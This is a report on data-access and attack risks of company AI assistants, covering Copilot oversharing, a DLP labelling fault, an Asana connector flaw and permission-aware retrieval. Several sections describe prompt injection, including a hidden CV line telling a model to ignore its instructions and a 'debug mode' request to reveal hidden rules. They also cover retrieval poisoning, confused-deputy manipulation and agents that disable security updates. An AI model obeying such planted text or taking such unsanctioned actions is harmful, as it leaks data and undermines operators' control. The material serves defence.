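# Operational and adversarial risks when companies deploy AI

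## How company AI assistants reach data, and the two ways they go wrong

A company AI assistant is a language model connected to the company's mail, files, calendars and business software. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It has no record of last week's contract or this morning's email unless the connection supplies it. Some assistants only answer questions from what they find. Others, usually called agents, can also use tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing records or running programs.

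The same connection can cause harm by accident or through an attack. Operational risk is the risk of accidents, such as an employee receiving data that nobody meant them to see or an agent deleting the wrong records. Broad permissions, bad configuration, faulty software or the model's mistakes can cause these accidents. Adversarial risk is the risk that someone deliberately manipulates an AI system into leaking data, giving false answers or taking harmful actions.

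### One request, step by step

An employee in purchasing might ask the assistant what the company agreed with a supplier about late deliveries. Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for Word, PowerPoint and its other office programs. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the company's data for relevant material, sends that material and the employee's question, or prompt, to the language model, and returns the model's answer to the employee.

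This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's input before the model answers. The alternative is to train the model further on the company's documents. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a trade-press guide, gives two reasons against that: the training is expensive, and the resulting model may not respect permissions. For example, a model trained on personnel files could repeat them to anyone.

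An AI assistant can go wrong because of who is using it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a builder can turn off sign-in, which lets anyone with the link use the agent. Microsoft makes sign-in the default and warns builders who change it. A builder who ignores the warning for convenience lets strangers in without any attack. In other cases the user is the attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to every part of the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

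Copilot next searches the mail, chats and documents in the company's tenant, its own space on a service that many organisations share. Copilot returns only what the signed-in employee could already open, so the protection depends on access control lists, the records of who may read or change a file or other resource. These lists often allow too much. Security staff call it oversharing when permissions let more people read a file than its owner intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the similar case of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An attacker at this step might steal the key that an assistant uses to identify itself to a file store. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identities from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration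 files and logs, and that anyone who holds one can use it.

The system then ranks what it has found. According to Microsoft, Copilot's index matches by meaning as well as by exact words, so a question about late deliveries can turn up a clause headed "delay penalties". But the closest match may not be the right document. A superseded draft may score higher than the signed contract, giving the employee last year's terms. An attacker can also exploit the ranking through retrieval poisoning, which means planting content in a document collection so that the AI retrieves it and answers wrongly or harmfully. Here, the attacker could plant a file in a shared folder, worded to match the questions that purchasing staff are likely to ask.

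The best passages go into the model's input, though sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP) may keep some out. A sensitivity label is a mark such as "confidential" on a file or email, which other software can act on. DLP is a set of rules that stop marked or sensitive data from being processed or sent in forbidden ways. If a bug stops the software from applying those rules, confidential passages go in anyway. Attackers can also exploit this step through prompt injection, which is text that an AI system reads as data but follows as instructions. For example, a retrieved email might contain a line addressed to the assistant rather than to its human reader.

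Many agents also draw on notes they saved during earlier work. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, points out that both accidental errors and attacks can enter through these notes. An agent can save a mistaken inference and later treat it as settled, or an attacker can place misleading content where the agent will read and save it. Any scan of the original document will have happened long before the agent acts on the note.

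Last, the model writes an answer or calls a tool. A model produces only text, so a tool call is text in an agreed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. The result goes back into the model's input and the model chooses the next step, so a single request may pass through the search, the input and the tools many times. Mistakes at this stage have direct effects. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent that is told to keep a server running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require a restart. An attack can end in exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI search company Perplexity, gives the example of a web page with hidden instructions that make a browsing agent read the user's calendar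 and send the entries to the attacker's server.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

The account an assistant works under determines what data any of these faults or attacks can reach. In the simplest arrangement, the assistant uses the employee's account. As Microsoft describes it, the employee signs in, the application passes on a token that proves this, and the assistant receives a new token carrying both its own identity and the permissions the employee has delegated to it. The assistant can then open only what that employee is allowed to open.

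An agent that works in the background has no user whose permissions it can use. Microsoft gives such agents their own identities and permissions, and lists monitoring network logs and running scheduled maintenance as examples of their work. Anyone who can influence such an agent, through a chat window or a file it reads, may be influencing something with more access than they have.

The agent may also run on the account of the person who built it. A builder in Copilot Studio can connect a tool with their own credentials, and everyone who later uses the agent reaches the connected service as if they were the builder. Microsoft warns that this can lead to oversharing of data or capabilities, and lets administrators forbid it. The oversharing can be unintentional, for example when someone in finance builds an agent to help the whole office.

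Employees also give agents their own passwords or local accounts. NIST further objects that this weakens accountability, because the agent's actions are recorded as the employee's. In October 2026, NIST published ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.

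All of this applies the rule of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access needed for the task. Li and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers. Agents make the rule harder to follow. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so an administrator can list the files it needs. An agent that accepts open-ended requests may need almost anything, so companies tend to grant it broad access in advance. Even the employee's own permissions allow more access than the request needs, because they cover the whole job and the request concerned one supplier.

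### Why the model cannot firmly separate instructions from data

Permissions limit what data the assistant can reach, but they do not determine whose instructions it follows after reading that data. Unlike most earlier software, a language model may follow instructions contained in the text it reads.

Databases had a related problem. In SQL injection, named after the language in which programs query databases, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can now prevent this reliably by setting the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value to store or look up, even if it looks like a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent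 fix. A model handles commands and all other text in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far.

His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The developer instructs the model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV follows as data. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the developer's instruction and the hidden text in one stream, and may act on either.

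Developers label each stretch of text in a chat system with a role, such as "system" for the operator's standing instructions and "user" for the person's request, and train the model to rank instructions by role. But as Li and colleagues explain, the application joins the labelled text into a single sequence before the model processes it, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents it from following the lower-ranked instructions. The ranking depends on training, and other learned behavior can work against it, since models tend to give more weight to recent text and their training rewards compliance with the latest request.

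Evidence on how much the habit protects is limited. Li and colleagues report that newer models follow the ranking better, but also that a text's tone and structure often sway a model more than the text's role does. Most of the tests they reviewed used conflicting instructions with little bearing on security, such as whether to write in capitals or how long an answer should be. Researchers have also tried building the roles into the numerical representation of each token, which Li and colleagues consider promising. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His argument from architecture supports the claim that there is no guarantee, but it does not show how often an attack on a well-trained model succeeds.

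### Injection, poisoning and jailbreaks

People often use the names of these attacks loosely. It helps to ask who the attacker is and how the text gets in.

| Attack | Who attacks | Channel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone who need not have access to the assistant | An email, document, web page or tool result that the assistant reads | The model follows instructions in the content |
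| Retrieval poisoning | Anyone who can add to or edit the document collection | The collection that the assistant searches | The AI retrieves the planted content and answers wrongly or harmfully |
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own prompts | The model breaks rules set by its developer or operator |

The person using the assistant is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an indirect injection. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also describes direct prompt injection, in which an attacker types into the chat that the model is now in debug mode and should reveal its hidden rules. That message also counts as a jailbreak, because a user is trying to get the model to ignore the operator's rules.

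An attacker can poison retrieval without planting any instructions. A planted price list with false prices is enough, and a model that repeats those prices is answering from the documents, as its operator intended. If the planted file does contain instructions, the attack is both retrieval poisoning and indirect injection. In either case the model itself stays unchanged, unlike in training data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the model while its developer is still building it.

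### The confused deputy

Security engineers named the underlying pattern long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone with less authority tricked it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an event about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating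 system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. Because the compiler had permission, the system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, present a version of the story as an access control list. The system owns the billing file, the compiler may write to it, and regular users may not. Every entry is correct, but the user's request still passes the check because the operating system tests the compiler's rights, not the user's. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user can then give the compiler only files that the user already has the right to use. The trick required no skill, and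 an honest user who typed the name of the billing file by mistake would have destroyed the same records.

An AI agent is often in the compiler's position. It holds authority from the company or the user, but it also takes in text from people who lack that authority. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Li and colleagues add that deputies can form chains, in which an agent with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to do what the first could not.

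David C argues that the language model is a worse case than the compiler, which engineers could repair by making it specify which authority it was using for which file. He calls the model "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably identify whose authority a given sentence carries, and he advises designers to assume that an attacker may at some point control the agent's tools. The main concern is then the blast radius, the harm an agent can still do despite all enforced controls.

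### Operational risk, adversarial risk and the official categories

This report uses "operational risk" as a convenient label, but the official documents on agents divide the risks differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort them under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Several of these headings cover both accidents and attacks. Behaviour, for instance, includes both an agent that turns off security updates and an agent that an attacker has manipulated.

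NIST came closer to a division by cause. In January 2026 its centre for AI standards published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and named three classes of risk:

- Adversarial attacks on models, either during training, through poisoned data, or during use, through means such as indirect prompt injection.
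- Models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted in them on purpose.
- Uncompromised models whose behaviour nonetheless threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. In plain terms, data reaches the wrong people, someone or something alters data or systems improperly, or a service stops working.

Attacks and backdoors fall under adversarial risk. NIST's class of uncompromised models overlaps with operational risk but is narrower, because NIST asked only about novel dangers that come from the model. Its examples are models that meet a goal as literally stated but defeat its purpose, or that otherwise pursue the wrong objectives. The class leaves out an overshared folder, which involves no misbehaviour by a model. Li and colleagues took a broader view in their reply to NIST's request, listing configuration errors, incorrect tools and infrastructure failures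 alongside model errors as causes of harm without an adversary. Anthropic argued in its reply that NIST's frameworks lacked a category for an uncompromised agent that does harm within its permissions.

The request also covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots and RAG systems that do not act on their own. It therefore largely leaves out assistants that only search and answer, although they can leak a salary file just as an agent can. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

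Later in 2026 US agencies moved towards separating accidents from attacks. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. It defines a type of incident in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's policies or controls. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it, so the definition excludes the results of prompt injection and backdoors. NIST is also considering a two-part revision of its general guide to handling computer incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other misuse, malfunction and unintended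 actions. This split would not exactly match the division between operational and adversarial risk, because misuse can be deliberate.

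## Microsoft 365 Copilot and files shared too widely

Microsoft 365 Copilot can reveal a confidential file simply because too many people have permission to read it, without any attacker, software bug or mistake by the model. Microsoft describes this oversharing as one of the most common risks for organisations that deploy Copilot. A company can tighten the permissions, or label sensitive items and block Copilot from using them. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft's software broke part of the labelling protection.

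### How permitted access turns into a leak

On December 1, 2026, Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted a comic sketch on TikTok in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security researchers already see such leaks. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, told him of "many cases" in which agents had given employees important information they should not have had. Bargury named no company and gave no figure. Microsoft gave a similar example at its own conference, in which an employee asks about the structure of her organisation and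 the answer includes confidential details of a coming reorganisation.

In a video for administrators, Microsoft acts out how this happens. Adele, a fictional saleswoman whose customers are pressing her for news of unannounced products, asks Copilot for the 2025 product plans. Copilot searches everything she can open, finds several confidential planning documents and answers with links to them. Meanwhile, a member of the planning team sees strangers' names among the people who have one of the documents open. Copilot's answer also mentions a code name, Project Thunderbolt, and Copilot suggests a prompt for more details. Adele uses it and gets the specifications and prices. With an ordinary keyword search, she would probably have needed to know the code name first.

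Copilot applied Adele's permissions correctly, but those permissions were broader than anyone intended. Most of Microsoft's examples concern SharePoint, where companies keep shared files on separate "sites" for teams and projects. For example, someone creates a public site, which the whole company can open, or grants access to "everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains every employee. Microsoft has also noticed that people upload important files without checking who can read the folder, and that some would rather share with a large group than pick out individuals.

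Other problems develop over time. An employee may change jobs but stay in the old project's group, or a site's owner may leave, with nobody left to notice who can read it. In the Microsoft blog post *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) describes another problem, broken inheritance, where the permissions on a file or folder no longer match those on the site around it. He attributes most internal oversharing to configuration rather than malice.

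Copilot treats company-wide sharing links differently from company-wide groups. On an event page posted by Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee explains that Copilot can show anyone in the company a file shared with "everyone except external users", but a file behind a sharing link stays out of a person's answers until that person has clicked the link. One exception, according to Microsoft, is that pasting a link into an email to many people can activate it for all of them at once. For example, if a link to a layoff plan went only to three directors, Copilot would not show the plan to other employees, even if the link would work for any employee who had it. If the same link were emailed to the whole department, Copilot could use the plan to answer questions from anyone in that department.

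These settings are older than Copilot. As John points out, a determined employee could already have found much of this material, but the search might have taken many hours, and few people bothered. Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems assuming this effort would deter curious people, but that agents do not get tired or frustrated. Microsoft likewise warns that companies can no longer rely on obscurity to keep files safe. Copilot can also expose files to people who are not looking for them, as when Brenda came across a layoff plan after asking for help with her goals.

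### Counting the files

The gap can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Brenda works in purchasing and needs 400 files for her job.

| Where the files are | Files she can open | Files she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing team's site | 1,200 | 300 |
| Files behind links that colleagues sent her and she has clicked | 100 | 60 |
| The company's handbook and forms, public on purpose | 700 | 40 |
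| The site of a project she left three years ago | 2,000 | 0 |
| A human resources planning site that its creator set to public | 1,500 | 0 |
| An ownerless site from an old office move, open to all employees | 4,500 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 |

Brenda can open 25 files for every one she needs. Reading all 10,000 at a minute each would take her more than four working weeks, and she would first have to learn that the sites exist. Copilot can search all of them whenever she asks a question. If the restructuring plan is on the human resources site, Copilot may well retrieve it when she asks about her goals for the first quarter, because the plan mentions her role and the same months.

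An administrator could remove most of Brenda's excess access by making the human resources site private, closing the ownerless site and taking her out of the old project group. She would lose access to 8,000 files and could still do her job. That would leave 2,000 files she can open, five times as many as she needs. Microsoft recommends "just enough access", which is another term for least privilege. Getting from 2,000 to 400 would be much harder, because purchasing staff share most of the remaining files for good reasons.

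A count like this gives a canteen menu the same weight as a layoff plan. One of the 9,600 unneeded files could account for nearly all the possible harm, so an administrator would do better to look first for sensitive files on widely shared sites than to try to reduce the total.

### How many companies checked first

Two 2026 surveys suggest that many companies connected AI to their files without a full clean-up, and that many others hesitated to connect it. Both surveys come from firms that sell software for managing Microsoft 365, which gives them a commercial interest in customers worrying about permissions.

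The polling company Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees for Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that 76% of organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% of respondents said they had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deployment. His headline slightly overstates this, because the remaining 57% includes organisations that did a partial review.

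The respondents described the same faults as Microsoft does. Forty-one percent of their organisations left SharePoint sites open to all staff, 33% had files shared with "Everyone", and 35% kept former employees' files available to current users. Ownerless teams, groups and sites were a key concern for 47% of respondents. Some open sites are harmless, like the handbook site at Brenda's company, so the 41% overstates the problem. A better measure is the 58% who told Syskit that departments could reach confidential content they should not see.

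Syskit contrasts that 58% with the 91% who were confident that AI would show users only what they are authorised to see, and presents the difference as misplaced confidence. But both answers can be correct, because Copilot checks only whether a user has permission to open a file. If a salary file is open to the whole company, Copilot can reveal it to any employee while still showing them only what they are authorised to see.

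Agents can make the problem worse because an employee whose own permissions are properly restricted can still reach a finance director's files through an agent that runs on the director's account. According to Poireault, 9% of respondents let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, and only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access.

Syskit also found that 90% of organisations had experienced or suspected a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive permissions in the past two years, and that 39% had confirmed one. The question was about Microsoft 365 in general, so neither figure measures how often an AI assistant leaked something.

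The other survey, CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (July 2026), reports that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments because they feared it would expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView questioned 279 people, 86% of them in the United States. The 66% figure doesn't separate short delays from cancellations. It can be consistent with Syskit's 76%, since a company may delay Copilot and deploy it later, and Syskit also counted other AI tools.

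Among executives and vice presidents, 73% had delayed or cancelled a deployment, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView's chief executive, who also recommends the company's product, says that senior people can see what AI would bring up. A simpler explanation is that senior people have more power to stop a project. CoreView also reports that 73% of enterprises worry that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, interprets the second figure as the share of delaying organisations that gave this concern as their reason, but CoreView's own release is the more reliable source.

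Organisations that delayed Copilot were also much more likely to be highly concerned about anonymous SharePoint links than those that had deployed it (48% versus 14%). Perhaps the companies that went ahead had cleaned up their links, or had worried less from the start. For choosing a remedy, CoreView's most useful finding is that 63% of organisations defer or limit reviews of who has access because they take too long. 46% of organisations struggle to get employees to complete them.

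### Tightening permissions, or watching for misuse

Microsoft lets administrators either hide an overshared site from Copilot or change who can open it. It recommends hiding a site only as a short-term measure. While the site is hidden, the wrong people can still open its files if they have a link or have used them before, and Copilot can't use those files to help the people who need them for work. Changing who can open the site takes longer but fixes the oversharing itself.

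Microsoft suggests dealing with overshared files in phases. In an optional pilot, a small group of employees gets Copilot with access to at most 100 popular, low-risk sites. During the wider deployment, administrators look for sensitive sites that are too open, hide the worst of them and restrict each to a named group. They also ask site owners to review who has access. Administrators then keep monitoring, because new sites and links can bring the problem back. Microsoft also advises changing the default sharing link from the whole company to specific people, and removing "everyone except external users" from the menu where employees choose whom to share with.

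Some of these tools work poorly on neglected sites. An access review needs a site owner, so Microsoft tells administrators to make sure every site has a valid one. Minasyan describes an automatic weekly check for oversharing, but by default it covers the 100 most active sites, which will usually exclude an abandoned site from an old office move. Administrators can run a custom check or use a separate tool that finds inactive and ownerless sites. That tool can make such a site read-only, which prevents changes to the files but does not stop Copilot from reading them.

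Automation has made the clean-up faster. Ke (2026) announced in *Latest enhancements for Copilot security, management, and analytics* that administrators could now disable overshared links in bulk. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that nobody can repair the permissions of a long-established tenant by hand. It recommends first hiding the obvious high-risk areas from Copilot and then using Microsoft's tools to find the rest.

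Bargury doubts that companies can keep sensitive data out of an agent's reach by restricting access. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares the effort to a game of Whac-a-Mole. Agents work on behalf of users, often on the users' own computers, and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He wants companies to assume that an agent will find something sensitive or misread what a user wants, and to focus on detecting this and reacting fast.

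CoreView's figures on unfinished reviews support his point about the workload. But his objection applies most strongly to correcting files one at a time, and many of the controls above apply to a whole site. In Brenda's company, three changes removed 8,000 of 9,600 unneeded files. Detection also comes too late to keep Brenda from reading the layoff plan, though an alert might lead someone to close the site before her colleagues ask similar questions.

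Microsoft's logs give companies the records they need for detection, including prompts, responses, references to the files Copilot opened and any sensitivity labels on those files. Few companies make full use of these records. Syskit found that 99% had audit logging switched on in Microsoft 365, but only 27% actively reviewed the logs with alerts. Deciding what should trigger an alert is also hard. Brenda's question was innocent and her access was valid, so the main warning sign was the file's sensitivity, which monitoring software can recognise most easily if someone has labelled the file.

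### How labels and DLP should keep Copilot out

A sensitivity label can stop Copilot from using a file only through other controls, mainly encryption and data loss prevention.

A company can set a label to encrypt the file and give each user specific rights over it. The VIEW right lets a user read the file, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy content out of it. Copilot and other supported AI apps return the content only if the user has both. A company can therefore let employees read a file while keeping its text out of Copilot's answers to them.

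DLP can prevent Copilot from processing labelled items, even if the items aren't encrypted. An administrator writes a rule that applies, for example, to any item labelled "Confidential". Copilot's search may still find the item, but the rule should keep its content out of the answer. According to Microsoft, the item can still appear in the answer's citations.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working. Its writer sent an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" with the label Confidential, then asked Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat window, about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That protects the text of a message but does not necessarily hide its existence. From a citation to "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", a user could already infer that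 a restructuring is planned.

The rule has other limits even when it works. It covers stored files only in SharePoint Online and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for individual employees' files, and emails only if they were sent on or after January 1, 2025. It does not cover calendar invitations or scan files that a user uploads directly into a prompt. Protection for email is also fairly new, announced in June 2025 with general release planned for August (Microsoft, 2025).

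Organisations passed simpler promises on to their staff. NHS.net Connect is a service for staff of Britain's National Health Service. Its *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) says that Copilot can access everything a user has permission to view except items labelled "Official Sensitive", and tells staff always to put that label on confidential and sensitive information. Staff who followed the policy would reasonably have believed that Copilot could not read a labelled email.

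### The fault in Drafts and Sent Items

In January 2026 customers found Copilot Chat summarising emails labelled as confidential, although their organisations had DLP rules against it. Microsoft tracked the problem as CW1226324. In its notice, the company blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Drafts and Sent Items folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

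Office365ITPros gives the main dates:

- On January 21, customers first reported the problem.
- On February 3, thirteen days later, Microsoft issued a service notice that explained the cause.
- On February 10, Microsoft wrote that a fix was spreading through its systems.
- Microsoft set February 24 for its next update and expected to have completed the repair by then.

This list does not include the date the fault began. Microsoft had planned the general release of email protection for August 2025, about five months before the first report. If the fault was present from the beginning, the rule had never worked for those two folders. If a later software change caused it, the exposure was shorter. Office365ITPros called on Microsoft to publish a report that would establish which was the case. It also asked how testing had missed the fault, since confidential messages are normally saved in Sent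 Items and checking that folder looks like an easy test. Office365ITPros ran its own Project Bunny test after the fix had reached its tenant.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported in February that Microsoft had not said how many organisations the fault affected, and that the National Health Service had flagged the problem internally.

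### Whether it matters that nobody saw anything new

Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. A spokesperson said that access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is meant to exclude protected content.

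The claim about access is plausible. According to Microsoft, the user had written the emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that Copilot presumably also got incoming messages quoted in the same threads, but the user would normally have received those too. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that one employee read another's mail. The immediate harm to most users was therefore probably small, and much smaller than in Brenda's case.

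However, the argument fails as a defence of the DLP rule. Copilot never returns items that the user lacks permission to open, so the rule only blocks items that the user is already authorised to see. Microsoft could have made the same argument if the rule had failed in every folder for every customer. The rule is meant to add a restriction that access control does not provide, and it did not do so in these two folders. The policies remained intact only in the sense that the administrators' settings were still in place.

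Customers had reasons to want that extra restriction. Minasyan, writing for Microsoft five months before the first report, gave the example of regulations that require organisations to block personal information from use in AI. Under such a rule, the breach occurs when the AI processes the data, even if the only reader is the person who wrote the email. Microsoft's documentation for the feature gives the hypothetical example of a company that wants to keep data covered by Europe's privacy law out of Copilot's summaries. Whether any customer broke a legal duty depends on its obligations and on what Copilot processed.

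A summary is also easier to pass on than the original. An employee who asks Copilot for a project overview may paste the answer into a message to colleagues without noticing that part of it came from a confidential draft. Keeping labelled mail out of the model's input protects against attackers as well. EchoLeak, an attack in which an outside email could make Copilot leak data, depended on what Copilot could read. Microsoft's statement addresses what users could see but not this risk, though no account of the fault mentions an attacker exploiting it.

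Office365ITPros accepts that exposure of drafts is less serious, because the user has not shared them with anybody, but insists that "a policy is a policy". It still recommends the DLP rule, along with hiding sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot. Together they give a company's files some protection if one control fails, but they do less for a person's own mailbox. Hiding a site has no effect on email, and permissions cannot help because the author has to be able to open the message. Even encryption would probably have made little difference, since authors normally hold full rights over what they write. The DLP rule was therefore probably the only barrier for many of these emails.

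Customers could do little about the fault itself. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, quotes a security company's AI director who put staff training first, but the staff in this case had already labelled their emails as instructed. Underhill's own advice, to test whether Copilot respects the labels, is more useful. An administrator could regularly repeat the Project Bunny test with a message in each mail folder. Banerjee (2026), in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable the existing protections were. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect a customer's data from changes in the code, whether intentional or not, and that this applies well beyond Copilot and Microsoft.

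## Search that ignores who is asking: the Asana fault and tests of access filters

At Microsoft, a mistake in the supplier's code switched off an extra layer of protection. At Asana, which sells project management software, a coding mistake in 2025 made it possible for one company to see another's data. The mistake was in Asana's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lets AI applications such as ChatGPT search a customer's projects and manage its tasks. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside data and tools.

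### What went wrong at Asana

Asana released the connector on May 1, 2025, as an opt-in feature. The fault appears to date from that release, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quoted Asana's notice to customers. Asana found the fault on June 4, took the connector offline and corrected the code. In its status updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the interruption as maintenance on June 5 and first mentioned a bug there on June 16. It notified customers that day, twelve days after finding the fault, and the connector was running again on June 17.

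Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the fault affected roughly 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana has more than 130,000 paying customers. It notified every customer with at least one person who had used the connector, so the figure of 1,000 may simply count those customers. The data at risk may have included details of projects and teams, discussions and uploaded files. There is no sign that anyone saw another company's data, but Asana asked customers to look through what they had received and delete anything that was not theirs, which suggests that it could not rule this out. An employee might not have noticed another company's task in a summary.

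Asana has said little in public about the cause. Its annual report for the year to January 31, 2026 mentions "a flaw in the implementation" of the feature. Jessica Lyons reported for The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. The most specific explanation comes from Lee Neely, an editor of the security newsletter SANS NewsBites. In *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Neely blames incomplete enforcement of access control, which let people reach the types of data they could normally see, but in other customers' accounts. If Neely is right, the software checked whether a person could read tasks but not which customer the tasks belonged to.

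UpGuard adds that the exposure stayed within the permissions of the connector's user, which could mean the person looking or the person whose data leaked. If it means the person whose data leaked, a customer whose staff had narrow permissions had less data at risk. Otherwise the customer could do little except leave the feature off, because tidying up permissions, the remedy for overshared files, does not help when the supplier's software fails to apply them.

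Asana stressed that nobody had hacked its systems, which would make this purely an operational failure. But an attacker with an account and the connector could have exploited the same fault. Ed Skoudis, another editor at SANS NewsBites, expects many more such flaws and urges penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, to learn to look for them.

### Similarity says nothing about permission

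No public account explains how Asana's connector searched, but company assistants often search in a way that makes this kind of leak easy unless developers add a check on who is asking.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and describe the usual process. Software splits each document into passages. An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software turns the question into a vector too and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

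similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, then divides by the vectors' lengths, |q| and |d|. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The formula has no term for the person asking, so when two companies' files are in the same index, one company's passage can come first in the other's search because it is the better match.

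Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the "relevance-authorization gap". They work for the software company Red Hat, and they would have the system return a passage d to a user u only if it meets two conditions:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

θ is the minimum score and P is the access policy. The rule is simple, but the results depend on when the software applies the second condition.

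Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, keep their files with the same service. An Alder employee asks what discount the company gives its largest customer. The search scores five passages, and the assistant gives the model at most three of them.

| Rank | Passage | Owner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memo approving the largest customer's discount | Birch | 0.91 |
| 2 | Notes on renewing the largest customer's contract | Birch | 0.88 |
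| 3 | Discount clause in the largest customer's contract | Alder | 0.86 |
| 4 | Board paper on discounts | Birch | 0.84 |
| 5 | Email saying when the discount ends | Alder | 0.79 |

The software can apply no filter, rank first and then remove Birch's passages, or remove them first and then rank.

| Method | Passages the model receives | Usable | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
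| Filter after ranking | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter before ranking | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0 |

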